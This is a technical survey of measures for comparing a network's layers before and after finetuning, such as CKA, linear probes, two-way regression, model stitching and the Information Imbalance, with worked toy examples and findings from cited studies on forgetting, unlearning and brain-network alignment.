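Five of the eight existing methods that Kim and Han compared changed in accuracy by no more than one point. Because a loss on old classes could cancel an equal gain on new ones, they also scored each group of classes separately. AFC's accuracy hardly changed on any group. They then froze the features after the first stage and trained only new classifiers in later stages. This reached a final accuracy of 60.5%, better than every method in the comparison except DER. The conclusion that most methods learned few useful features therefore does not depend on CKA.

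The low scores in the same study are harder to interpret. Plain finetuning gave low CKA in the later layers, and so did the extractors that DER added when Kim and Han compared them with the original. Plain finetuning had made the features less useful, whereas DER keeps every old feature and adds new ones, which is close to case (b) of the four-feature example. Kim and Han's two-dimensional maps showed that the features had moved a long way both under plain finetuning and in the network trained on all classes together, although the finetuned network got 8.2 points worse and the jointly trained one got 10.4 points better.

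### What a pair of probes can separate

Scoring old and new classes separately amounts to using two probes, one for each set of labels. Kim and Han trained a single classifier for all 1,000 classes, in which old and new classes compete for the same images, and two separate classifiers avoid this competition. Suppose that in the four-feature example the old labels depend on all four original features and the new labels only on the features that finetuning adds.

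| Change | CKA | Old-task probe | New-task probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Two features forgotten | 0.707 | falls | unchanged |
| (b) Four features added | 0.707 | unchanged | rises |
| (c) One feature replaced | 0.707 | falls | rises |

The two probes together distinguish all three cases, but only because we chose labels that depend on the right features. If the old labels depend only on the two features that survive in case (a), the old-task probe's accuracy doesn't change even though the layer loses half its features. Similarly, the new-task probe doesn't detect new features that the new labels don't depend on. A probe can also miss the loss of a feature that does matter if another feature predicts the label just as well.

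Each probe also measures only a net change. If a layer lost a feature that helps with the old task but gained a better one, the old-task probe's accuracy would rise. The new-task probe's accuracy can rise without any new feature if an old one becomes stronger and so easier to learn from limited examples. Davari, Asadi and colleagues caution that task performance may not capture everything a network retains about its earlier data.

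For the satellite classifier, one probe would use ImageNet labels and the other land-use labels. We could use them to check whether the layer still supports telling dog breeds apart, but not whether it still responds to a texture that neither dataset labels.

### A low score without learning or forgetting

CKA can also collapse when a layer has learned and forgotten nothing of interest. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, copy a layer's activations, leave those for some images where they are, and move the rest a distance $c$ in one direction. This strengthens, or adds, a response pattern $u$ that takes one value on the moved images and another on the rest. Its strength grows with $c^2$, so at large distances it swamps everything else in the copy, and

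$$\mathrm{CKA} \;\to\; \frac{u^\top K u}{\|K\|_F}.$$

The numerator is the amount of the original layer's variation that lies along $u$. The limit is close to zero if the original layer barely separated the two groups of images. Davari, Horoi and colleagues state the same limit in terms of the size of the unmoved group, its average activation and the layer's effective number of dimensions.

The first test used artificial data, with 10,000 points in each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions. Moving all the points in one cube together left the distances within each cube unchanged and kept the cubes separate. But CKA quickly fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11 for these cubes.

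The second test used the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, from which a linear classifier could classify 10,000 training images with about 91% accuracy. Davari, Horoi and colleagues then moved the representations of all the images in one class in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and moved representations fell to nearly 0, but the same classifier remained more than 90% accurate on both. Moving the representation of a single image could also lower CKA, though it had to move much further.

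In the whole-class test, the layer could already distinguish the class, and the move only strengthened that distinction. This is an extreme version of the earlier example in which one feature grew from strength 1 to 6.46. The single-image test differs slightly because moving the image can create a response pattern that the layer did not have before, though hardly anyone would call a pattern that picks out one image in 10,000 a learned feature.

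The experiments don't show how often finetuning does this. Davari, Horoi and colleagues moved the points by hand, and they say that some of the changes they study may not arise in many applications. In a further experiment, though, they trained a network to reach chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy went from 85.9% to about 85.5%. In the version they inspected, training had pushed a group of images from one class away from the others, although they had not specified this method.

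High scores can also mislead. The early layers of a normally trained network had fairly high CKA with those of a network trained on random labels, and even with those of an untrained network, although their filters looked very different. High CKA in the early layers is therefore weak evidence on its own that useful features survived, and the ResNet probes in the two-task test are better evidence.

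### Unlearning scored against retrained networks

The practice has continued into 2026, with Yong and colleagues judging unlearning by the CKA between the unlearned network and ten networks retrained without the forgotten class. This compares the network with what it should have become rather than what it was, but the score is still symmetric.

The paper's appendix adds linear probes trained on all the classes, including the forgotten one. The table shows both measures for the forgotten class. After each of the four unlearning methods listed, the network's output accuracy on that class was 0%.

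| Network | CKA with retrained networks | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | 98.2% |
| Another retrained network | 0.800 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0.603 | 70.2% |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 74.7% |
| POUR-P | 0.627 | 83.4% |

Of these four methods, POUR-P is closest to a retrained network by CKA but furthest from it by probe accuracy. SCRUB has a lower CKA than the original network, which has forgotten nothing, but its probe accuracy almost matches that of a retrained network. Amnesiac's CKA of 0.087 doesn't show whether its features were scrambled, but the probe can still largely identify the class from them.

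The disagreement arises partly because this CKA uses only images of the forgotten class. It compares how the two networks arrange images within that class, while the probe tests whether the class can be separated from the other classes.

Yong and colleagues also compare the average shift in activations from the original network to the unlearned one with the average shift from the original to a retrained one. The cosine between the two shifts is 1 if they point the same way. For SCRUB, it was 0.925 on the forgotten class but −0.280 on the retained classes, compared with 0.956 and 0.543 for another retrained network. Because both shifts are measured from the original network, the cosine can show that unlearning moved the layer in the wrong direction. It still can't distinguish lost features from new ones, because it uses only the average activation.

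### Slow drift in finetuned language models

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on an artificial grammar in which hidden symbols expand, level by level, into sequences of tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol has six interchangeable expansions, or synonyms. They then finetuned the models only on sequences built from three of the six, and the models soon almost stopped producing the other three. The study does not compare two networks' layers.

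To find out whether a model still understood the deleted synonyms, Luo and colleagues took a sequence $x$ and replaced one permitted expansion with a deleted synonym, giving $Rx$. They then compared the activations $\hat h$ that the same model produced for both versions, after standardising each of the $d$ units:

$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat h(x)\cdot \hat h(Rx)\big].$$

A value near 1 means that the model treats the synonyms alike. The value was still near 1 when the model stopped producing the deleted synonyms, and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

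Swapping $x$ and $Rx$ does not change $q$, so the direction comes from following $q$ over training. Even then, a fall in $q$ could mean either that the model lost track of the symbol the synonyms share, or that it kept the symbol and gained a feature that marks deleted synonyms. Two other results point to loss. A linear probe for the shared symbol deteriorated on the same timescale, and the model became worse at predicting what follows a context containing deleted synonyms. None of these tests measures new features in general, and the main experiment introduces no new rules to learn.

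Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random fluctuations in the weight updates. Their optimiser changes each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. Steps in a consistent direction move a weight about $\eta t$ after $t$ steps, so the time to cover a given distance is proportional to $1/\eta$. Steps in random directions move it only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$, so the time is proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Across three learning rates, the time until the model stopped producing deleted synonyms scaled as $1/\eta$, and the time for $q$ to fall scaled as $1/\eta^2$.

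They found a similar delay in a model pretrained on English and French and finetuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100. To test its knowledge of French, they compared its activations for coherent sentences with those for the same sentences with the words or word fragments shuffled. The two sets of activations became much more similar only after step 100. Here a rise in similarity signals forgetting, whereas in the grammar experiment a fall does, because the model should represent shuffled sentences differently from coherent ones but represent synonyms alike. In two larger code-writing models finetuned to use particular formatting styles, the delay appeared only in limited cases.

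## Predicting each layer from the other

Probes detect only the changes that some label depends on. Linear regression between the two layers needs no labels, because it uses one layer as the target. We fit a linear map that predicts every unit of the pretrained layer from the units of the finetuned layer, and call the share of variance it explains the retained share. Predicting the finetuned layer from the pretrained layer in the same way gives the inherited share.

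Let $S$ be the centred activations of the source layer and $T$ those of the target layer on the same images. The score is

$$R^2(S \to T) = 1 - \frac{\min_B \|T - SB\|_F^2}{\|T\|_F^2},$$

where $B$ holds one weight for each pair of a source unit and a target unit. The numerator is the error left after the best fit, and the denominator is the target's total variation. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the map does no better than guessing each unit's average. In practice we fit $B$ on some of the images and compute the score on the rest.

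The asymmetry comes from counting only the target's variance. If the source has a feature that the target lacks, the map gives it zero weight and loses nothing. If the target has a feature that the source lacks, no choice of weights removes the error. We can see this in the response patterns too. With $X$ for the pretrained layer and $Y$ for the finetuned layer, the retained share on the fitting images is

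$$R^2(Y \to X) = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i\, r_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}, \qquad r_i = \sum_j (u_i^\top v_j)^2.$$

Each $r_i$ is the fraction, between 0 and 1, of pretrained feature $i$ that the finetuned layer can reproduce. The pretrained strengths $\lambda_i$ act as weights, while the finetuned strengths $\mu_j$ don't appear. These roles are reversed for the inherited share.

The table shows both scores for the four-feature example and adds two changes in strength. The values are calculated from invented numbers and assume enough images for an exact fit.

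| Change | CKA | Retained share | Inherited share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Two features forgotten | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (b) Four features added | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| (c) One feature replaced | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| One feature grown from strength 1 to 6.46 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One feature shrunk from strength 1 to 0.01 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In case (c) the new feature has strength 1.22, so the inherited share is $3/4.22 = 0.71$. Regression separates the cases that CKA could not. The two regression scores also avoid the flaw in the two factors of CKA², which change when a whole layer is rescaled.

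### Faded features and weak features

In the last row of the table, a feature has fallen to a hundredth of its old strength but still counts as fully retained. Strength is a variance, so the feature's amplitude has fallen only to a tenth, and unregularised regression makes up for this by multiplying it by ten. The later layers make no such correction unless finetuning happened to adjust them, so the signal they receive may be too faint to affect the output. A retained share of 1 therefore means that a linear map can still recover the information, though the network itself may not use it.

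Target features have the opposite problem, because the score weights them by strength. In the photograph example, losing the right-angle pattern (strength 4) leaves a retained share of 0.80, and losing the water pattern (strength 16) leaves 0.20. CKA gave 0.97 and 0.24 for the same losses, so regression exaggerates the difference less. But a layer could still lose dozens of weak features and keep a retained share near 1.

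One could rescale the target's principal components to equal variance before fitting, so that weak features count as much as strong ones. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) does this when predicting the features of DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, from the known positions of objects in rendered scenes. The score was 0.17 with the 32 strongest components and 0.01 with all 768. Because rescaling gives even negligible components equal weight, the number of components kept can determine the result.

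Could we catch faded features by forbidding the map to amplify single directions? Suppose it may only rotate the source layer and scale it as a whole. Then a little algebra gives

$$R^2 = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*^2}{\operatorname{tr}(K)\,\operatorname{tr}(L)}$$

whichever layer is the target. The faded feature now lowers the score to 0.80, but in both directions, and cases (a) and (b) both score 0.50 in both directions. The expression is the square of normalised Bures similarity, one of the symmetric scores that Harvey and colleagues analyse. Almudévar and Ortega found that scores based on rotation and scaling track CKA closely in fully connected networks, with an $R^2$ of 0.937 between the two measures. So the freedom that lets regression rescue a faded feature is hard to separate from the freedom that gives it a direction. It is probably better to keep the flexible map and report the change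 in strength separately.

### Overfitting, penalties and stray variation

Wide layers can predict almost anything on the images used for fitting. If a source layer has 768 units, a common width for vision transformers, and its activations are random numbers unrelated to the target, a regression fitted on 1,000 images still explains about 77% of the target's variance on those images. On new images, the same map has an expected $R^2$ of about −3.3 if the activations are normally distributed, which is much worse than guessing the average. Fitting on 20,000 images raises the expected value to about −0.04, almost as good as guessing the average. Testing on held-out images reveals overfitting but doesn't prevent it, so a low retained share from a small image set may only mean that the regression had too little data.

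The usual fix is ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\alpha\|B\|_F^2$ on large weights. The penalty makes the score depend again on the strengths of the source's features. A source pattern of strength $\mu$ contributes only a fraction $\mu/(\mu+\alpha)$ of its full prediction, so weak source features count for less. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the layer with one faded feature gets a retained share of 0.79 and an inherited share of 0.99. If the feature had grown from 0.01 to 1 instead, the two values would be swapped. Because of the penalty, fading counts as partial forgetting and growth as partial learning, which some researchers may want.

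A fixed penalty also lowers the score of any layer whose activations are small overall. Kutluozen and colleagues measured how well an untrained copy of DINOv3 predicts object positions. The $R^2$ was 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 when they chose the penalty by cross-validation, which tries several values on held-out data. If finetuning shrinks a layer's activations, a fixed penalty could therefore reduce the retained share even when no feature has been lost. Bringing both layers to a common scale and choosing the penalty separately for each direction avoids most of this problem.

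Stray variation is harder to deal with. Suppose that finetuning keeps the four features and adds unrelated variation of strength 0.01 in each of 400 other directions. The additions total 4, so the inherited share drops to 0.50, as it would if the network had learned four strong new features. CKA is 0.995, because it squares the strengths, which makes the additions almost negligible. In this one respect, CKA gives the more sensible answer. Listing the unexplained variance by direction would show whether it comes from a few strong features or hundreds of tiny ones.

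### Two-way prediction between brains and networks

Neuroscientists have used regression between representations the longest, and for years they used it in only one direction. A typical example is *Brain-Score*, a benchmark that ranks vision networks by their similarity to the brain. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes fitting a regression, restricted to 25 components, to predict the response at each recording site in a monkey's visual cortex from a network's activations. The regression is fitted on 90% of the images and tested on the remaining 10%. A network can score well on this test even if it has many features that the brain lacks.

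Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, tested the other direction by using recordings from macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, to predict the units of artificial networks. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the images were 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, against natural backgrounds, plus 300 outlines, drawings and other variations. Networks that explained about 50% of the neural variance often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Predicting one monkey's neurons from another's worked about equally well in both directions.

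The monkey comparison is an important control because it suggests that recording noise alone does not produce the asymmetry, but it is less clear whether it controls for size. A few hundred recording sites can linearly predict at most a few hundred directions in a layer with many thousands of units, whereas the numbers of sites recorded in two monkeys are probably much closer. This is less of a problem in finetuning, where the two layers normally have the same width.

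Muzellec and Kar also used the reverse direction to separate "common" units, which they could predict from the neurons, from "unique" ones, which they could not. The common units were more relevant to behaviour. In a finetuned layer, the same procedure would identify the units, or better, the directions, that cannot be predicted from the pretrained layer.

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to reduce the asymmetry through training. They trained an image network without labels and added a term to its objective that controls how steeply the strengths of one layer's principal components fall off. Using 3,200 images, they fitted ridge regressions in both directions between that layer and 168 sites in macaque IT cortex. Each neural response was averaged over 50 presentations, and they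 corrected for the remaining noise. With the steepest fall-off, the share of the layer's variance predicted from the neurons rose from 12% to 29%.

A steeper fall-off puts more of the layer's variance into fewer directions, which makes the layer easier to predict. In case (b) of the four-feature example, if one of the old features also grows to strength 6.46, the inherited share rises from 0.50 to 0.70, even though the layer still has four new features. This effect could explain part of the rise from 12% to 29%. Kostousov and colleagues did find that the effective number of dimensions fell as the fall-off steepened.

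They summarise the two directions with an index from Muzellec and Kar, the harmonic mean $2ab/(a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the shares of variance explained each way. The index rose from about 20% to 31%, and they describe the accompanying drop in the prediction of neurons as modest. But solving the index for the missing direction gives roughly 60% before and 33% after. These estimates are rough, especially the first, because the published values are rounded and summarise several models, but they suggest a large drop that is not visible in the rising index.

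Other symmetric summaries of the two shares also hide the direction. In both cases (a) and (b), the plain average is 0.75, the harmonic mean is 0.67 and the minimum is 0.50. Almudévar and Ortega use the minimum because they are testing for equivalence, and a failure in either direction rules it out. Someone who wants to know what finetuning did should keep the two numbers separate.

### Rich layers predict almost anything

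A high retained share on held-out images, even when the regression had plenty of data, does not establish that the finetuned layer has kept the pretrained features, because a sufficiently wide layer can often predict a target that it never learned. Kutluozen and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulation where the true variables are two coordinates. An untrained network about 100 units wide was enough for a linear map to recover both coordinates almost perfectly. Predicting the network's features from the coordinates gave an $R^2$ of only about 0.2, because most of the layer's variation consisted of other, nonlinear functions of the coordinates.

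In each of two trained networks of width 1,024, a linear map from the layer recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of 1.000. Predicting the layer from the coordinates gave an $R^2$ of 0.99 for the network trained with weight decay and 0.78 for the one trained without it. The forward score was at its maximum for both networks, so it could not show that a good part of the second network's variance came from something other than the coordinates.

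Trained vision networks show a similar gap. In scenes with four people and two animals, DINOv3's features predicted the twelve position coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.88, while the coordinates predicted the features with an $R^2$ of 0.18. For an untrained copy, the $R^2$ for predicting features from coordinates was 0.02. Across three DINOv3 models, the $R^2$ for predicting coordinates from features rose from 0.855 in the smallest to 0.914 in the largest, while the $R^2$ for predicting features from coordinates fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

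Here one side of the regression is a short list of known variables instead of a second layer, so the lesson about wide layers applies to finetuning but the specific values don't. One could recompute the retained share with an untrained network of the same design in place of the finetuned one. If the untrained network predicts 0.60 of the pretrained layer, a finetuned score of 0.65 is weak evidence that finetuning preserved much of that layer.

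Kutluozen and colleagues also derive a ceiling that helps interpret low scores. A source with $r$ independent directions can explain at most the share of the target's variance contained in the target's $r$ strongest principal components. For the twelve coordinates in one set of scenes, the ceiling was 0.61 and the actual score was 0.21, about a third of it. If a finetuned layer has collapsed to ten directions, its retained share cannot exceed the share of variance in the ten strongest pretrained features. A score near that ceiling would mean that the ten surviving directions are the main old ones, while a score far below it would mean that the layer now uses its few directions for something else.

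A related objection is that prediction scores reveal little about what a network computes. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, examined two-layer linear networks, where they could describe every setting of the weights that solves a task. In some solutions the hidden layer keeps only what the task needs, while in others it also carries irrelevant information about the input, which the output layer ignores or cancels. Braun and colleagues took random walks through the solutions of each type and used regression to predict one hidden layer from another, over ten such walks.

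Prediction scores depended more on the type of solution than on the function the networks computed. Layers that carried extra information predicted those that carried less well, even when the networks computed different functions. Predictions in the opposite direction scored lowest, even when the networks computed the same function, because a layer with few independent directions cannot reproduce one with many.

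A finetuned network may therefore have a low retained share and an inherited share near 1 simply because it stopped carrying information that its output never used, so it forgot features without its outputs changing. A layer can also gain features that the network's output never uses. In ReLU networks, Braun and colleagues add hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. The outputs stay exactly the same, but regression would count those units' activations as new features unless the old layer could already predict them.

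### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching also uses the later layers. We cut two networks at the chosen layer and join the early part of one to the late part of the other through a small trainable adapter, such as a single linear layer. We keep both networks frozen and train the adapter on the task of the network that supplies the late part. The score is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the intact network that supplied the late part.

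For the satellite classifier, the retained direction feeds the finetuned early layers into the pretrained late layers and tests on ImageNet. A high score means the finetuned layer still provides the information the pretrained late layers use to tell dog breeds apart. The inherited direction feeds the pretrained early layers into the finetuned late layers and tests on satellite images. A low score means the finetuned late layers depend on something the pretrained layer did not provide. The layer resets by Ramasesh and colleagues tested much the same thing as the retained direction, but without an adapter to realign features that had only rotated.

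Stitching has a direction for the same reason regression does. An adapter can discard information but cannot restore it. Almudévar and Ortega trained adapters in both directions for 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. The difference between the two directions was most often near zero, but it was large for many pairs. These pairs include layers at different depths, where we would expect information loss anyway, so we can't tell from this result how often finetuning produces an asymmetry.

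Stitching and direct prediction can disagree. Almudévar and Ortega often found stitched accuracy above 95% of the original for layers that predicted each other poorly. Such layers may share everything the task needs and differ in the rest. Stitching therefore won't detect the loss of a feature that the late layers ignore. The stitching score also depends on how fine the labels are. When Almudévar and Ortega grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader ones, the score rarely fell. A finetuned layer that can no longer separate terriers from spaniels may still score well if the labels only distinguish dogs from other animals.

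Stitching has the same problem with faded features as regression, because a linear adapter can also amplify them. The adapter also trains on labels, and this training doesn't require its output to resemble the layer it replaces, so it may learn another way to produce the right answer through the late layers. Almudévar and Ortega warn that the scores also depend on the adapter's capacity and on noise in its training.

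### Information lost and information gained

Almudévar and Ortega connect stitching and regression through usable information, which is the information that a chosen family of predictors can extract. Let $Z_{\text{pre}}$ and $Z_{\text{fine}}$ be the two layers' activations and $T$ the thing to predict, such as an image's label. Write $H(T \mid Z)$ for the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family reaches when it sees $Z$. The loss is cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. Two conditional informations then describe the change:

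$$\text{lost} = H(T \mid Z_{\text{fine}}) - H(T \mid Z_{\text{pre}}, Z_{\text{fine}})$$

$$\text{gained} = H(T \mid Z_{\text{pre}}) - H(T \mid Z_{\text{pre}}, Z_{\text{fine}})$$

The lost information is how much the pretrained layer helps predict $T$ when the predictor already has the finetuned layer, and the gained information is the same quantity with the layers swapped. Both subtract $H(T \mid Z_{\text{pre}}, Z_{\text{fine}})$, so lost minus gained equals $H(T \mid Z_{\text{fine}}) - H(T \mid Z_{\text{pre}})$, which is the change in an ordinary probe's loss.

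A joint probe, which takes both layers as input, can therefore split this net change into the information that finetuning removed and the information it added. Suppose a probe for the old labels has a loss of 0.60 both before and after finetuning, but the joint probe reaches 0.45. Finetuning has then removed information that would lower the loss by 0.15 and added information that offsets it. The joint probe has twice as many inputs and overfits more easily, so this comparison also needs held-out images.

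Almudévar and Ortega estimate the quantities by stitching, which restricts the predictors to one network's existing late layers, with or without an adapter in front. The lost information is the loss of the best stitched network minus the loss of the original pretrained network, or zero if the stitched network does better. Swapping the two networks gives the gained information. The paper defines both quantities for a single task. We cannot subtract one from the other if we measure lost information on the old labels and gained information on the new ones, as seems natural for a finetuned network, because the two numbers then refer to different tasks.

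When the target is the other layer itself, the same definitions lead to regression. If we model the prediction errors as Gaussian with the same fixed variance in every unit, minimising cross-entropy is the same as minimising squared error. After dividing by the target's variance, the lost information is one minus the retained share, and the gained information is one minus the inherited share. With linear predictors, the lost share is 0.50 in case (a), 0 in case (b) and 0.25 in case (c). The gained shares, in the same order, are 0, 0.50 and 0.29.

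Almudévar and Ortega prove that enlarging the family of predictors never lowers the retained and inherited shares. With no limit on the predictor's power, the measure would be useless for many layers. If no two images produce the same activations in either layer, an unlimited predictor could in principle identify the image from one layer and look up its activations in the other, so finetuning would appear to have changed nothing. Almudévar and Ortega regard the choice of family as a freedom that lets researchers fit the measure to their purpose. For finetuning, the natural choice is a predictor about as powerful as the layers that will use the features. A linear map is a reasonable stand-in for a single layer but a poor one for a deep stack. Almudévar and Ortega's experiments used only supervised image classifiers and did not include transformers.

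## Comparing nearest neighbours in each direction

A linear map can miss information that finetuning has re-encoded nonlinearly. Comparing nearest neighbours does not require choosing a map. If images that are close together in one layer are also close together in another, the first layer predicts the second, at least locally. The reverse may not hold, so this comparison also has a direction.

### The Information Imbalance

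Glielmo and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind, the Information Imbalance, in 2022. To compute it from layer A to layer B, we run the same $N$ images through both layers and follow these steps:

1. Take one image and find its nearest neighbour in layer A.
2. In layer B, sort all the other images by their distance from the starting image and look up the neighbour's rank. The closest image has rank 1.
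3. Do this for every image, average the ranks and multiply by $2/(N-1)$.

Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, write this as

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^{B}_{i,\,j^*(i)},$$

where $j^*(i)$ is the nearest neighbour of image $i$ in A and $r^B$ is its rank in B. If neighbours in A are still neighbours in B, the value is close to 0. If A carries no information about B, the neighbour can land anywhere in the ranking and the value is about 1. A low value therefore means good prediction, the opposite of $R^2$. With 1,000 images, a value of 0.10 means that the nearest neighbour in A has an average rank of about 50 in B.

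Acevedo and colleagues illustrate the asymmetry with the parabola $y = x^2$, where $x$ determines $y$ but $y$ determines $x$ only up to its sign. If we draw many values of $x$ evenly between −1 and 1, the Information Imbalance is 0 from $x$ to $y$ and 0.67 from $y$ to $x$, because half the time the nearest neighbour in $y$ comes from the other side of the parabola. Linear regression explains none of the variance in either direction.

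Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, explain how to read the two values together. Two layers are locally equivalent if both values are near 0 and independent if both are near 1. Otherwise, the layer that predicts the other better is the more informative one. For a finetuned layer this gives:

| Pretrained to finetuned | Finetuned to pretrained | Likely change |
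|---|---|---|
| low | low | Little information lost or gained |
| low | high | Information lost |
| high | low | Information gained |
| high | high | Much of the information replaced |

### The four-feature example

The table below gives the Information Imbalance for the four-feature example, assuming unlimited images and features that are independent and normally distributed across them.

| Change | CKA | Finetuned to pretrained | Pretrained to finetuned |
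|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Two features forgotten | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0 |
| (b) Four features added | 0.71 | 0 | 0.33 |
| (c) One feature replaced | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| One feature grown from strength 1 to 6.46 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

The two values separate the cases that CKA could not, but they don't equal the proportion of features lost or added. The value is 0.46 in case (a), where half of the pretrained layer's features are lost, and 0.33 in case (b), where half of the finetuned layer's features are new. The more features two images share, the fewer other images can come between them, even if their remaining features differ. The same proportion of lost features therefore gives a lower value in a layer with more features.

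Ranking the distances discards their sizes, so the result doesn't measure how strong a feature is. Strength still affects the result, because strong features largely determine which images are close. Under the same assumptions, if a layer has one feature of strength 16 and one of strength 4, losing the weaker one gives a value of 0.33 from finetuned to pretrained, and losing the stronger one gives 0.78.

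When finetuning weakens a feature without removing it, the result depends on the number of images. Suppose one of the four features shrinks to strength 0.01. With unlimited images, both values are 0. With a small sample, the weakened feature has little effect on which images are nearest neighbours in the finetuned layer, so the value from finetuned to pretrained moves towards 0.20, the value for losing the feature altogether. Adding images would therefore reduce the measured forgetting without any change to the network.

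Neighbour ranks are less affected by stray variation than regression is. In the earlier example with weak, unrelated variation in 400 directions, the inherited share dropped to 0.50, but the Information Imbalance from pretrained to finetuned is only about 0.01.

### Tests on artificial data

Acevedo and colleagues tested the Information Imbalance on artificial data with 2,500 samples. In one test, $X$ consisted of ten independent normal variables and $Y$ was a linear transformation of $X$ plus noise. They varied how many independent directions the transformation kept, from one to ten. The Information Imbalance was significantly lower from $X$ to $Y$ than from $Y$ to $X$, which correctly identified $X$ as the more informative. CKA tracked the overall loss of similarity but could not show whether $X$ or $Y$ had lost information.

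The other test compared 100 normal variables with a subset of the same variables. This resembles case (a), or case (b) if we treat the subset as the pretrained layer. The Information Imbalance again showed which set had more information. But when Acevedo and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 variables, the gap between the two directions became small. CKA was close to 1 there even when the subset contained only a small fraction of the variables.

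High dimension may be less of a problem in real layers, because a layer's activations often vary in far fewer directions than the layer has units. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied five language models with 4,096 units per layer. They estimated the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent features needed to describe the activations locally, and found that it was on the order of ten. They also pointed out that ranks can be used to compare layers of different widths.

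The word "information" in the measure's name has some theoretical support. Del Tatto and colleagues showed in 2024 that, approximately,

$$\Delta(A \to B) \gtrsim 2\,e^{-D-1}.$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares the distribution of distances in B for pairs of images that are extremely close in A with the distribution for all pairs. If A carries no information about B, $D$ is 0 and the bound is 0.74, well below the actual value of 1. Umar and colleagues worked out the bound for simple normal distributions and found it tight when the two sides nearly agree. Values near 0 are therefore a better guide to shared information than values near 1. Umar and colleagues say that the behaviour in high dimensions and between spaces of unequal dimension still needs to be understood.

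### Asymmetries in trained networks

The studies in this section use the Information Imbalance to compare separately trained networks, different layers, or different inputs. None uses it to compare a network before and after finetuning, so their results show that large asymmetries occur, but not how often finetuning causes them.

Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, compared four vision networks on 10,000 images. DINOv2 learned without labels, iGPT learned to predict the next pixel, and ViT and ConvNeXt learned to classify images. The late layers of DINOv2 predicted iGPT and ViT better than those networks predicted them:

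| Other network | Other network to late DINOv2 layers | Late DINOv2 layer to other network |
|---|---|---|
| iGPT | up to 0.92 | 0.6 or lower |
| ViT | 0.6 | 0.4 or lower |
| ConvNeXt | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Mahaut and Baroni grouped images by edge density, colour warmth and texture to find out what the extra information might be. They counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared a group with it. Chance would give 15.2%, and in the early layers of every network the figure was above 48%. It fell in the later layers of the two classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2. Mahaut and Baroni suggest that these properties account for at least part of what the classifiers predict poorly. The properties cannot explain the whole pattern, because ConvNeXt also discards them, yet its comparison with DINOv2 was symmetric. The same procedure would still be useful after finetuning, since it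 can link an asymmetry to properties that neighbouring images no longer share.

Umar and colleagues compared networks with the same design, some trained on correct labels and others on partly randomised labels. They used small fully connected networks for handwritten digits and convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. In small networks, the hidden layers trained on noisy labels were slightly more informative. Once the networks had more parameters than training images, the layers trained on correct labels became more informative. In the largest networks, both values approached 0.

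They also tested the direction in practice by training digit networks on completely random labels and comparing their hidden layers with layers whose random weights had never been trained. In the larger networks and datasets, with about 20 or 30 parameters per training image, the untrained layer was more informative by this measure. It was also more useful, since a classifier for the correct digits was more accurate when it used the untrained layer.

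In the same experiment, layers trained on correct labels and untrained layers came to predict each other almost perfectly as networks and datasets grew. Two low values after finetuning would therefore not prove that the layer had kept features it learned in pretraining. As with regression, the comparison should include an untrained network of the same design.

Acevedo and colleagues fed captions to DeepSeek-V3, the largest language model in these studies, and the matching photographs to DINOv2. The lowest Information Imbalance was about 0.10 from DeepSeek-V3 to DINOv2 and about 0.30 in reverse, a clear asymmetry. When the captions were shuffled so that they no longer matched the photographs, the values were close to 1, so the shape of the two spaces alone does not explain the match.

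### When the two directions barely differ

In other cases the two directions give nearly the same value. De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) compared a convolutional network with three vision transformers on images of textures in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*. Most of their results were symmetric, with values around 0.5, so they averaged the two directions. Averaging in a finetuning comparison would hide whether the network had learned new features or forgotten old ones, as other symmetric scores do.

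They describe layers with values around 0.5 as mutually predictable, but by the definition above, 0.5 is halfway between perfect prediction and none. With 5,640 images in each set, a value of 0.5 means that an image's nearest neighbour in one layer ranks about 1,410th in the other on average. If a finetuned layer gave 0.5 in both directions, we should suspect that much of its information had been replaced.

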